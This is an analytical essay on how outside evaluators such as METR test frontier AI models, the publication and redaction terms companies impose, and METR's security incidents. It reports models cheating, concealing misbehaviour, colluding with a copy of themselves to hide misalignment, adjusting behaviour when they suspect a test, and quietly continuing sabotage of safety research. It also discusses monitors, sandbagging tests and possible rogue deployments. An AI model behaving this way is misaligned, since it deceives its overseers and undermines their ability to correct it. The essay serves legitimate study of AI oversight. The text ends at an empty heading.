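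METR also learned from OpenAI's incidents and its own tests that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In one of the incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the behaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that testing a model before release could never settle whether training was making models better behaved or just better at hiding misbehaviour, since an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

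OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarizes METR's report. The summary mentions the high rate of cheating and METR's view that the time horizon wasn't robust, but leaves out the three estimates and the warning about better-behaved successors. It also adds OpenAI's explanation that the cheating may come from training the model to follow instructions and persist. That explanation is plausible, and OpenAI links to the full report, but someone who read only the system card would get a milder impression of METR's findings.

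### What chains of thought reveal

OpenAI lets evaluators read chains of thought that it hides from customers. One reason to hide them is distillation, in which a rival collects a model's outputs and trains its own model to imitate them. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models using large numbers of automated queries. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists chains of thought, both raw and summarised, among the data that can help with distillation and jailbreaks. A chain of thought is probably more useful to an imitator than an answer alone, because it includes the steps that led to the answer.

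Hiding the chain of thought may also help safety. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since such training would push a model to conceal its intentions. If customers could read the raw text, a company would be tempted to train it to look presentable, which would make it a worse guide to what the model was doing.

METR used another AI model to search GPT-5's reasoning from 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When METR staff read some of the reasoning, they saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, but in others it guessed wrong. METR said it also found many cases of cheating in the reasoning.

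Other evaluators have found that a model's reasoning can change how a good result should be interpreted, since a model that suspects a test may behave well because of it. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when told that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. It answered correctly anyway. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52 per cent of these samples the reasoning showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

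The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research was already under way. The model actively continued the sabotage about 1 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports that in 76 per cent of those cases, the model discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought but didn't mention it to the user. The institute also found that automated monitors were much less reliable when they could see only the model's actions. An evaluator who couldn't see the chain of thought would probably have missed much of this behaviour.

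This access has had limits. The institute could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not that of the earlier models it used for comparison, so it treated those comparisons with caution. For Codex-Max, METR examined only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. The connection that showed the reasoning also lacked "zero data retention", a promise that the developer won't store what the evaluator sends. An evaluator that wants to keep its test questions secret might reasonably hesitate to use such a connection for its best tasks. Researchers also disagree about how sensitive chains of thought are. Charnock and colleagues, who devised the access levels AL1 to AL3, put raw chains of thought in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues adopt the same levels but put them in AL2.

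### Who approves the text

METR's reports on Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both open with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post". METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It was free to publish anything that depended only on information that was now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

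This right covered a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, because much of the verdict depended on what OpenAI had shared. OpenAI approved a text that described its model as cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which suggests that it wasn't using its review to remove all bad news. Neither evaluation tested how OpenAI would respond to the harder case of a report that a model was too dangerous to release. METR's joint report on four companies, by contrast, did not need the companies to approve its text.

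OpenAI describes its review a little more broadly than METR does. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it approves publications for confidentiality and "factual accuracy". Checking accuracy can prevent mistakes, but disagreements about whether a risk is real are often about facts, so the check could extend to a publication's conclusions.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One allows an evaluator to use its work in research publications if the use isn't commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using that model. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A third ends the duty of confidentiality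 after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish results from versions that are generally available, but not from versions that were never generally available.

This last condition could matter for safety testing because evaluators often learn most from a version without safeguards, which a company may never release. Under it, evaluators could disclose results for the ordinary version once the model launched, but they would still need approval to disclose the more revealing ones. The excerpts are illustrative, and METR's own contract may differ.

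The Future of Life Institute compared publication terms across eight developers in its winter 2025 index, drawing largely on the companies' own survey answers:

| Developer | Reported terms for external evaluators |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Need no approval for independent tests of a released model; need approval for work done under NDA before release |
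| Google DeepMind | Choose their own methods and hand over their data and analyses; company staff write the reports |
| xAI | May publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | May publish without approval once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Nothing reported |

OpenAI's terms look fairly ordinary compared with other developers' terms. Google DeepMind didn't name its evaluators, so an outsider couldn't easily ask them whether its account was fair. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the most permissive terms, but the evaluator it named, a research academy under China's industry ministry, may have its own reasons to stay quiet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its diverse external testing.

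Money and access can also affect what an evaluator feels able to write. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers and says payment never depends on the result. METR takes no payment, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free usage. An evaluator that annoyed a developer could lose both, whatever its contract said about publication.

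### How METR guards what it learns

Developers share more with an evaluator they trust to keep secrets, so METR has built much of its working routine around confidentiality. Its policy covers companies' data as well as METR's own funding, policy work and relationships with companies. It sorts this information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". Staff start document and chat channel names with the level, and the software prevents anyone from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

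The strictest level covers unreleased models. Even within METR, only the researchers on an evaluation may know when the testing will happen or which company made the model. They use the model's animal codename even in private conversations where both people know the real name, and call the developer, for example, the "playful-panda lab". For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing code that only the people involved can open. Its testing platform shows researchers only the transcripts they have permission to see.

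METR checks recruits' backgrounds and references and trains them one-to-one in confidentiality, including through mock interrogations. It keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews what went wrong and praises people who handle information carefully.

These habits probably make developers more willing to share. They also prevent most of METR's staff from reading the transcripts behind a sensitive evaluation, so fewer colleagues can notice a mistake before OpenAI's lawyers see the draft.

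METR's two security incidents in 2026, the stolen key in March and the exposed database in May, both began outside this most protected area. The key was on a server rented by a researcher who had no access to sensitive data. The researcher was running AI agents there behind a login page, but had used AI to write the app, and a flaw in the code silently disabled the login. METR suspects the attacker found the server by looking through newly registered websites. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that lets software use a company's models, and the agent gave it.

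METR was slow to notice that the thief was using up about $600,000 of credits, because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computation and produce many strange error messages. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key. METR told the developer, wiped the researcher's laptop and replaced the passwords and keys on the server. Outside security consultants confirmed that the thief had taken nothing except the one key.

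In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public websites and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. METR shut down almost all its public services while it investigated, including a transcript viewer with the bug that exposed the database. It restored the faulty part a few days later without noticing the bug.

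The hackers had probed the viewer in passing. To read the sensitive transcripts in the database, they would have had to find the bug and then pick out the right files without triggering any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely. METR found no sign that they had accessed outputs from private models, hidden chains of thought, or anything about architectures, training, release dates or companies' internal incidents.

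METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public websites onto separate systems and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. It deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering account, although it first showed the text to several AI companies and made minor wording changes at their suggestion.

### Proposals for secure access

METR devised most of these precautions itself, and other evaluators have their own. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, set up a taskforce, supported by Google, to find common rules. Between October and December 2025 it held three workshops with AI developers, evaluators and security experts. Hurel and colleagues used the discussions to develop a framework that matches types of access to types of risk and suggests precautions for each.

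The framework distinguishes stealing a model from "capability reconstruction", in which an adversary learns enough about its training to build something similar. It rates ordinary queries as a low risk for reconstruction and a medium risk for theft, since they allow distillation. It rates detailed access to training data as a high risk for reconstruction, because methods and data pipelines are "the blueprint". By this logic, full and frank answers to METR's questions about training could be more sensitive than weeks of testing through an API. This may help explain why OpenAI's review removed the checklist's exact language.

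Permission to change a model's internals gets the highest risk ratings overall, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Stolen passwords, and access that stays open after a project ends, make every other risk worse.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Most of their real-world examples involve ordinary customers, employees or criminals, but one is close to an evaluator's situation. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The evaluators of OpenAI's models don't receive the weights, so they couldn't cause a leak of that kind.

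The suggested precautions include:

- **Technical.** Developers would keep the weights in protected hardware, give evaluators connections that work only for the agreed test, and make passwords expire automatically.
- **Procedural.** Both sides would log and review testing sessions, vet staff, and close accounts when the work ends.
- **Contractual.** Agreements would require evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access, report breaches, destroy data afterwards and never collect outputs for distillation.

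Some of these measures would have helped METR. The March theft would have ended sooner if the key had expired after a few days, or if the developer had watched for unusual use. Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on what the access levels mean, adopt shared security standards, and pool information about incidents to replace expert guesses with data.

Some of the precautions could hinder evaluators. A developer that logs and reviews testing sessions can detect theft, but it can also read the test questions. The EU's Code of Practice instead commits developers not to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. The framework also barely addresses publication. Its contractual terms protect the developer's property and would shield good-faith researchers from legal liability, but none gives an evaluator the right to publish a conclusion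 that the developer dislikes.

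## METR's joint report on four companies

METR had more freedom to publish in a pilot it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February to May 2026. Each company decided which of its own non-public facts METR could print, but none could veto the final report, the *Frontier Risk Report*. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval for the full text of its separate reports on OpenAI's models. The *Frontier Risk Report* was more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

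### How the pilot worked

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and then combine the results into a public judgement on whether the industry in aggregate posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI. A company-wide assessment can cover models that only the company's own staff use, and METR can repeat it without waiting for a launch.

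The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. It also answered METR's questions about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR also ran its own tests, which, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026), included eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. Companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their AI agents had misbehaved.

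METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR based the industry report, released on 19 May, on the approved facts, its tests of public models and the published literature. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission). It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against efforts to find them or shut them down.

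Cotra, who ran the process, describes two drawbacks of working this way. METR had to justify each question in advance, which left no room to discover problems nobody had thought of. And for months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to more peers, a "whole host" of new considerations came up. Secrecy can therefore weaken a report even if it removes no facts, because people who might have improved the argument see it late.

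The report also came out nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Some of the delay must have come from writing 300 pages.

### Silent exit

A company could leave the pilot for any reason, without its departure being made public, until it approved non-public information for publication. METR wrote the private reports first, so a company could apparently read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay. This probably made it easier to join, because companies could not know in advance what METR would find.

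The drawback is that readers can't tell whether the companies in the report are typical. Suppose ten companies join a similar scheme and five have a serious problem. Four of those five leave, and the other six companies stay. The published report then covers six companies, only one of which has a serious problem. A reader who took those six as typical would put the rate at about 17 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

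More generally, if a share b of companies has a bad finding and a share q of those leave, the share with a bad finding among the companies that stay is

b(1 − q) / (1 − bq).

Readers can't calculate b from the published rate without knowing q. In the example, the published rate of one in six would be the true rate if no companies had left. If 95 per cent of the companies with bad findings had left, the true rate would be 80 per cent.

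A reader can still learn something about the companies that stayed. In the example, each had an initial 50 per cent chance of a serious problem, and staying lowers this to 17 per cent before the reader looks at any evidence. METR's findings about those companies are also no less true because another company left. But readers can't infer anything reassuring about companies outside the report, or about the industry as a whole, which METR had set out to assess.

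If readers knew which companies had joined, they would treat an exit as bad news, much as buyers in Grossman's model treat a seller's silence, and few companies would want to leave. Silent exit removes this pressure because readers can't tell a company that left from one that never joined. METR could publish the number of companies that joined without naming them, but there are so few frontier developers that "five joined and four finished" would lead readers to guess which one had left.

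Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company left the pilot. METR says it has piloted frontier risk assessments with Amazon as well as the four participants. This isn't evidence that Amazon left, because METR may have worked with it on a different project, and naming a company that had left would defeat the purpose of a silent exit.

The report's conclusion suggests that selection wasn't extreme. Four companies stayed and approved evidence for a report concluding that their own agents could plausibly start running without permission. A bad finding alone evidently wasn't enough to make them withdraw, though they may have minded it less because it applied to all of them.

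### Redaction and pooling

Companies that stayed could redact non-public information about themselves or have METR present it without naming them. METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective.

The report opens with a redaction summary, an evaluator's public statement of whether a company removed material and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't mark the gaps, so a quick reader of the summary might think that the companies had removed very little.

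Readers learn from a summary like this whether METR thinks the missing material matters to its own conclusions. That may not help a regulator with a different question, such as how one of the companies handles incidents. Several redactions that each seem minor could also matter together. In its later assessment of Anthropic alone, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

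Silent exit also weakens the redaction summary. A company with a finding so serious that METR would flag its redaction could avoid that attention by leaving the pilot. Readers therefore have less protection against the most serious omissions than against moderately serious ones.

Anonymity gives a company little protection when the report covers only four. If METR describes an incident at "one company", a member of the public has a one in four chance of guessing which company it was. Each of the other three companies can rule itself out, so its chance is one in three. If one of them learns from a new recruit that another company wasn't involved either, only two candidates remain.

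Pooling, or reporting the companies' answers together, has a different weakness because it may show more agreement than exists, at least on points that METR doesn't consider important enough to flag. According to METR, the companies stated that they did not intentionally train their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also reported that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without the chain of thought. When a fact holds for all four companies, readers learn each company's answer, and the companies may not mind because none of them stands out. If one had answered differently, a sentence about "three of the four" would have cast suspicion on all of them, and the company that differed could have asked METR to remove it.

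METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This makes sense for capabilities, because each company would learn from a ranking of internal models how far ahead or behind it was, and in some of the race models that knowledge leads competitors to take more risks. The reason is weaker for safety practices. Without comparisons, customers and regulators can't tell which company is the most careful, and a company that is doing badly has less reason to improve.

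### Working relationships

One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report, telling them that this was a courtesy and not a request for approval. It made some edits for accuracy or to add information. METR describes these edits as minor, but readers cannot check this. Sharing a draft is an easy way to catch mistakes, though it also gives companies a last chance to press for softer wording.

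METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot, including the offer of silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Most editors would cut such a claim, but flattering claims of the same quality might not get the same scrutiny.

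A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This seems right as long as participation is voluntary. METR can't produce this kind of report without access, while a company that refuses access probably loses some goodwill at most. Letting companies leave silently makes the imbalance worse, because they can then keep the goodwill. Each company also had a lot of bargaining power just before it approved its facts, because METR could still lose that company from the report.

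Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a harsher version of this criticism about Anthropic's later plan to give METR staff ongoing access inside the company. Gyges argues that METR knows Anthropic can shut it out if it doesn't "play nice", and that accepting millions of dollars' worth of free usage from AI companies compromises METR's independence much as cash would. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

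METR relies on donations, but it accepts none from employees of frontier developers and promises to disclose conflicts of interest that it can't remove. These rules address conflicts over money better than conflicts over access. But Gyges's main complaint is that METR can't do the job of a bank regulator, and METR didn't present the pilot as doing anything like that. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

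Cotra expects evidence transparency to make it harder for companies to get away with using overly friendly evaluators. The pilot only partly achieved that transparency. Readers could examine hundreds of pages, but METR alone judged whether the missing material was important.

### METR's case for the pilot

METR says the pilot was an advance despite these limits. That seems fair, since METR had no right to disclose the findings of its earliest work. In the pilot, it studied the best internal models of four competing companies and published an alarming conclusion without needing their permission.

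METR's launch announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, goes a little further, saying that the companies had "no editorial control". That is true of the conclusions, but each company could keep its own non-public facts out of the text, so it had some control over what evidence appeared.

METR also told its supporters that its broad analysis and deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. Its access was broader than in its tests of single OpenAI models, but some of the evidence was still what companies said about their own training, as with the assurance checklists that OpenAI had filled in.

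The new publication terms didn't immediately become standard. METR still needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms for future work.

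METR considers regular assessments of whole companies much more promising than tests tied to the launch of a single model. In May it tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Repeating the exercise could also make silent exit less of a problem, because readers would notice if one of the four companies were missing from a second report and ask why.

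## The METR assessment inside Anthropic and its redactions

Anthropic took part in METR's four-company pilot, but METR has also worked with Anthropic alone. Since October 2025, METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses its own models, usually with access to more information than the public had. In November 2026, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

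### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first review covered a pilot report on sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and METR agreed. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2025) followed up on Anthropic's arguments, it obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their documents several times. This process lets a reviewer fill gaps before publication, but outsiders see only the result after the company and its reviewer have worked through their disagreements.

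METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in March 2026. METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, along with a draft critique of the report from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR could compare all this with its own measurement of the model's time horizon and with early results from tests it hadn't released. METR published two versions of its review, one for the 11 February version of Anthropic's report and one for the 3 March version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ, so readers could see how the text had changed. They couldn't do this with the draft of the joint report.

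A reviewer can check whether omitting each of five passages would make the public version misleading, but the number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a company is withholding. In May 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had no specific redactions in that report that it wanted METR to comment on. Yet the report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

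A company can therefore keep a whole survey private without redacting anything, by summarising it in a sentence. A reviewer who checks only the redactions would miss this omission.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer should host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. In the passage Gyges quotes, he wanted them to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

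Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. It said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

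METR had done narrower work of this kind before. Its *Updates* page lists a three-week project in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. An evaluator in this position can follow up on something unexpected the same day, whereas in the four-company pilot METR had to justify each question in advance and wait for an official answer.

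The publication terms were also better than some of METR's earlier ones. For the November assessment, METR gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information. In return, under an approach to transparency that METR published on 14 October, METR could tell readers about the redactions and how far its findings depended on them. Anthropic couldn't suppress METR's conclusions, whereas the review of Anthropic's "high-stakes settings" section, published on 20 October, had still been subject to a veto.

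Conclusions and non-public information are not always easy to separate. If METR had concluded that a particular training technique caused a third of the speed-up, that would be both a finding about risk and a non-public fact about how Anthropic trains its models. The freedom to publish conclusions is therefore most useful when they are very general. EconoTimes describes Anthropic's power as covering "certain sensitive findings", which sounds narrower than the right METR describes.

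Gyges doubts that any of this amounts to a check, mainly because Gyges thinks METR's people are too close socially to Anthropic's to be independent. Gyges also points to METR's funding, which recently included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. For comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Gyges considers Anthropic's power to end the arrangement the least of these problems, but the fear of losing access seems to put more pressure on METR than a grant that passes through two organisations.

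METR's November publication gives some reason to think that METR wasn't simply protecting Anthropic. It told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, and it criticised the wording of one of Anthropic's reports. But Anthropic allowed these statements or had agreed to them in advance, so they don't show what would happen if METR found something much worse.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving

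METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over that period. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

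That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, spent on a single question. It would be very little for an inspection of the whole company, which is how Gyges pictures the task. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement behind this uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had been rising by 10 points a year and then began to rise by 19, the ratio would be 1.9, and one year at the new pace would bring as much progress as 1.9 years at the old one. METR did in fact get a ratio of 1.9, but the answer depends a good deal on how one does the analysis:

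| What METR estimated | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2; a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

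The confidence interval covers only the statistical noise in the main analysis. Changing the method gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would probably make the later improvement look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could be a reason to trust Anthropic's own trend over the pooled one.

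METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress, not of all progress. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, it would have been 1.2 without AI's contribution to the increase, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 times for a rise from 1 to 1.3 and about 2.1 times for a rise from 1 to 3. These figures probably understate AI's total effect, because Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier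 period.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. He says the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and he regrets Anthropic's redactions about bottlenecks.

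### What the redactions affect

METR's assessment, like its joint report, includes a summary of redactions, but this one is much less reassuring. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's highest-level conclusions.

To show what was missing, METR included a table that sorts the important evidence by whether METR was free to discuss it. METR says this table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is better than leaving the gaps unmarked, because readers learn which arguments have hidden parts. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so readers can't always judge from the descriptions how strong the hidden parts are.

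The redactions probably do the least damage to the headline estimate, because Anthropic sells its models and outsiders can test them, plot the scores over time and see whether the pace has changed. Outsiders can't determine in the same way what caused the change or what might slow it down. The answers depend on how researchers spend their time, how much computation goes into experiments and which ideas have stopped working, and only someone inside the company can see these things. These questions also matter more for the future, because a speed-up from a one-off increase in staff or computing power might fade, whereas a speed-up from AI could lead to further speed-ups.

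METR's judgement is harder for readers to rely on because much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Brinsa describes the estimate of about two as the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so even people with the same access didn't all reach the same view.

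Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. METR's analysts study the hidden evidence and judge that they would be four times as likely to see it if AI were the main cause as if it were not, which would raise the reader's probability from 50 to 80 per cent. A sceptical economist with the same documents might judge that they were only one and a half times as likely, which would raise it to 60 per cent. Neither has misreported anything, so a reader who can't see the documents has to choose which analyst to believe.

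### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic publicly said its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its private estimate was just under two, with the caveats that this was probably too high but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The omission matters because the public wording excludes a speed-up of more than two, which Anthropic privately considered plausible.

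METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate but misleading about how sure the company was. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 60 per cent chance that its estimate was too high. That would leave a 40 per cent chance that the true figure was higher than the estimate, and since the estimate was so close to two, the chance of a figure above two would not be much lower. Few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would guess that Anthropic might put the odds close to 40 per cent.

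Anthropic's private caveats were mixed, but its belief that the estimate was probably too high supports the public wording. METR's later finding that the pace of progress had doubled doesn't contradict the August sentence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with its speed without AI. METR was comparing how fast the models were improving with how fast they had improved in an earlier period. On the rough calculation above, METR's doubling would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than two.

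Benzinga also reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. This does not necessarily mean that research was moving several times faster. If writing code took up a third of a project's time and AI reduced that third to nothing, the whole project would run only one and a half times as fast. Estimating the speed of research from the share of code also requires knowing what else takes up researchers' time, which Anthropic has a better reason to keep private.

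The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A flat statement that the speed-up was below two gave the public less reason to ask whether they had crossed it than the private estimate would have.

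The missing caveats would have been of little use to a competitor, and Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it evidently allowed the comparison to be published in November. If the caveats had been a serious trade secret in August, they would probably still have been one in November.

The system worked in this case because an outsider read both versions, noticed the difference and told the public. But the correction came almost three months after the report, and it depended on METR having the private text and permission to discuss it.

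### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic described the redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of what METR saw plausibly fits that description. An evaluator who wants to know why a company is speeding up will look for the methods, tools and ways of working that made the difference, and a rival would look for the same things. A company can publish the result of a test of whether a model can help with hacking and keep its training methods private, but the best evidence of how AI speeds up research may be close to a set of instructions for achieving the same speedup.

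Anthropic's reason for the redactions fits some kinds of evidence better than others. Details of how AI agents run experiments could save a competitor months, and figures for training compute are also sensitive. A rival would usually learn much less from a survey in which researchers guess how much faster they work with AI, since the rival could survey its own staff. Outsiders don't know how many of the redactions were of each kind, so they can accept Anthropic's reason in general and still doubt that it covers most of the best evidence.

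The redactions also do little about another way disclosure can speed up rivals. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors change their behaviour because they learn how far ahead or behind they are. Anthropic let METR publish that its progress had roughly doubled and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck. Those findings were probably the part of the assessment most likely to make a competitor hurry. The redacted evidence behind them could help a rival copy Anthropic, but it could also have given readers reasons to be more or less alarmed.

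Concern about competitors is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to more people in confidence. Anthropic had refused to give the unredacted assessment to a House of Commons committee, but a parliamentary committee or another evaluator isn't going to train a rival model. Although each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, going from one outside reader to three would add much less risk than publishing everything, and it would give the public more than one opinion of the evidence.

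### How much evidence should be public

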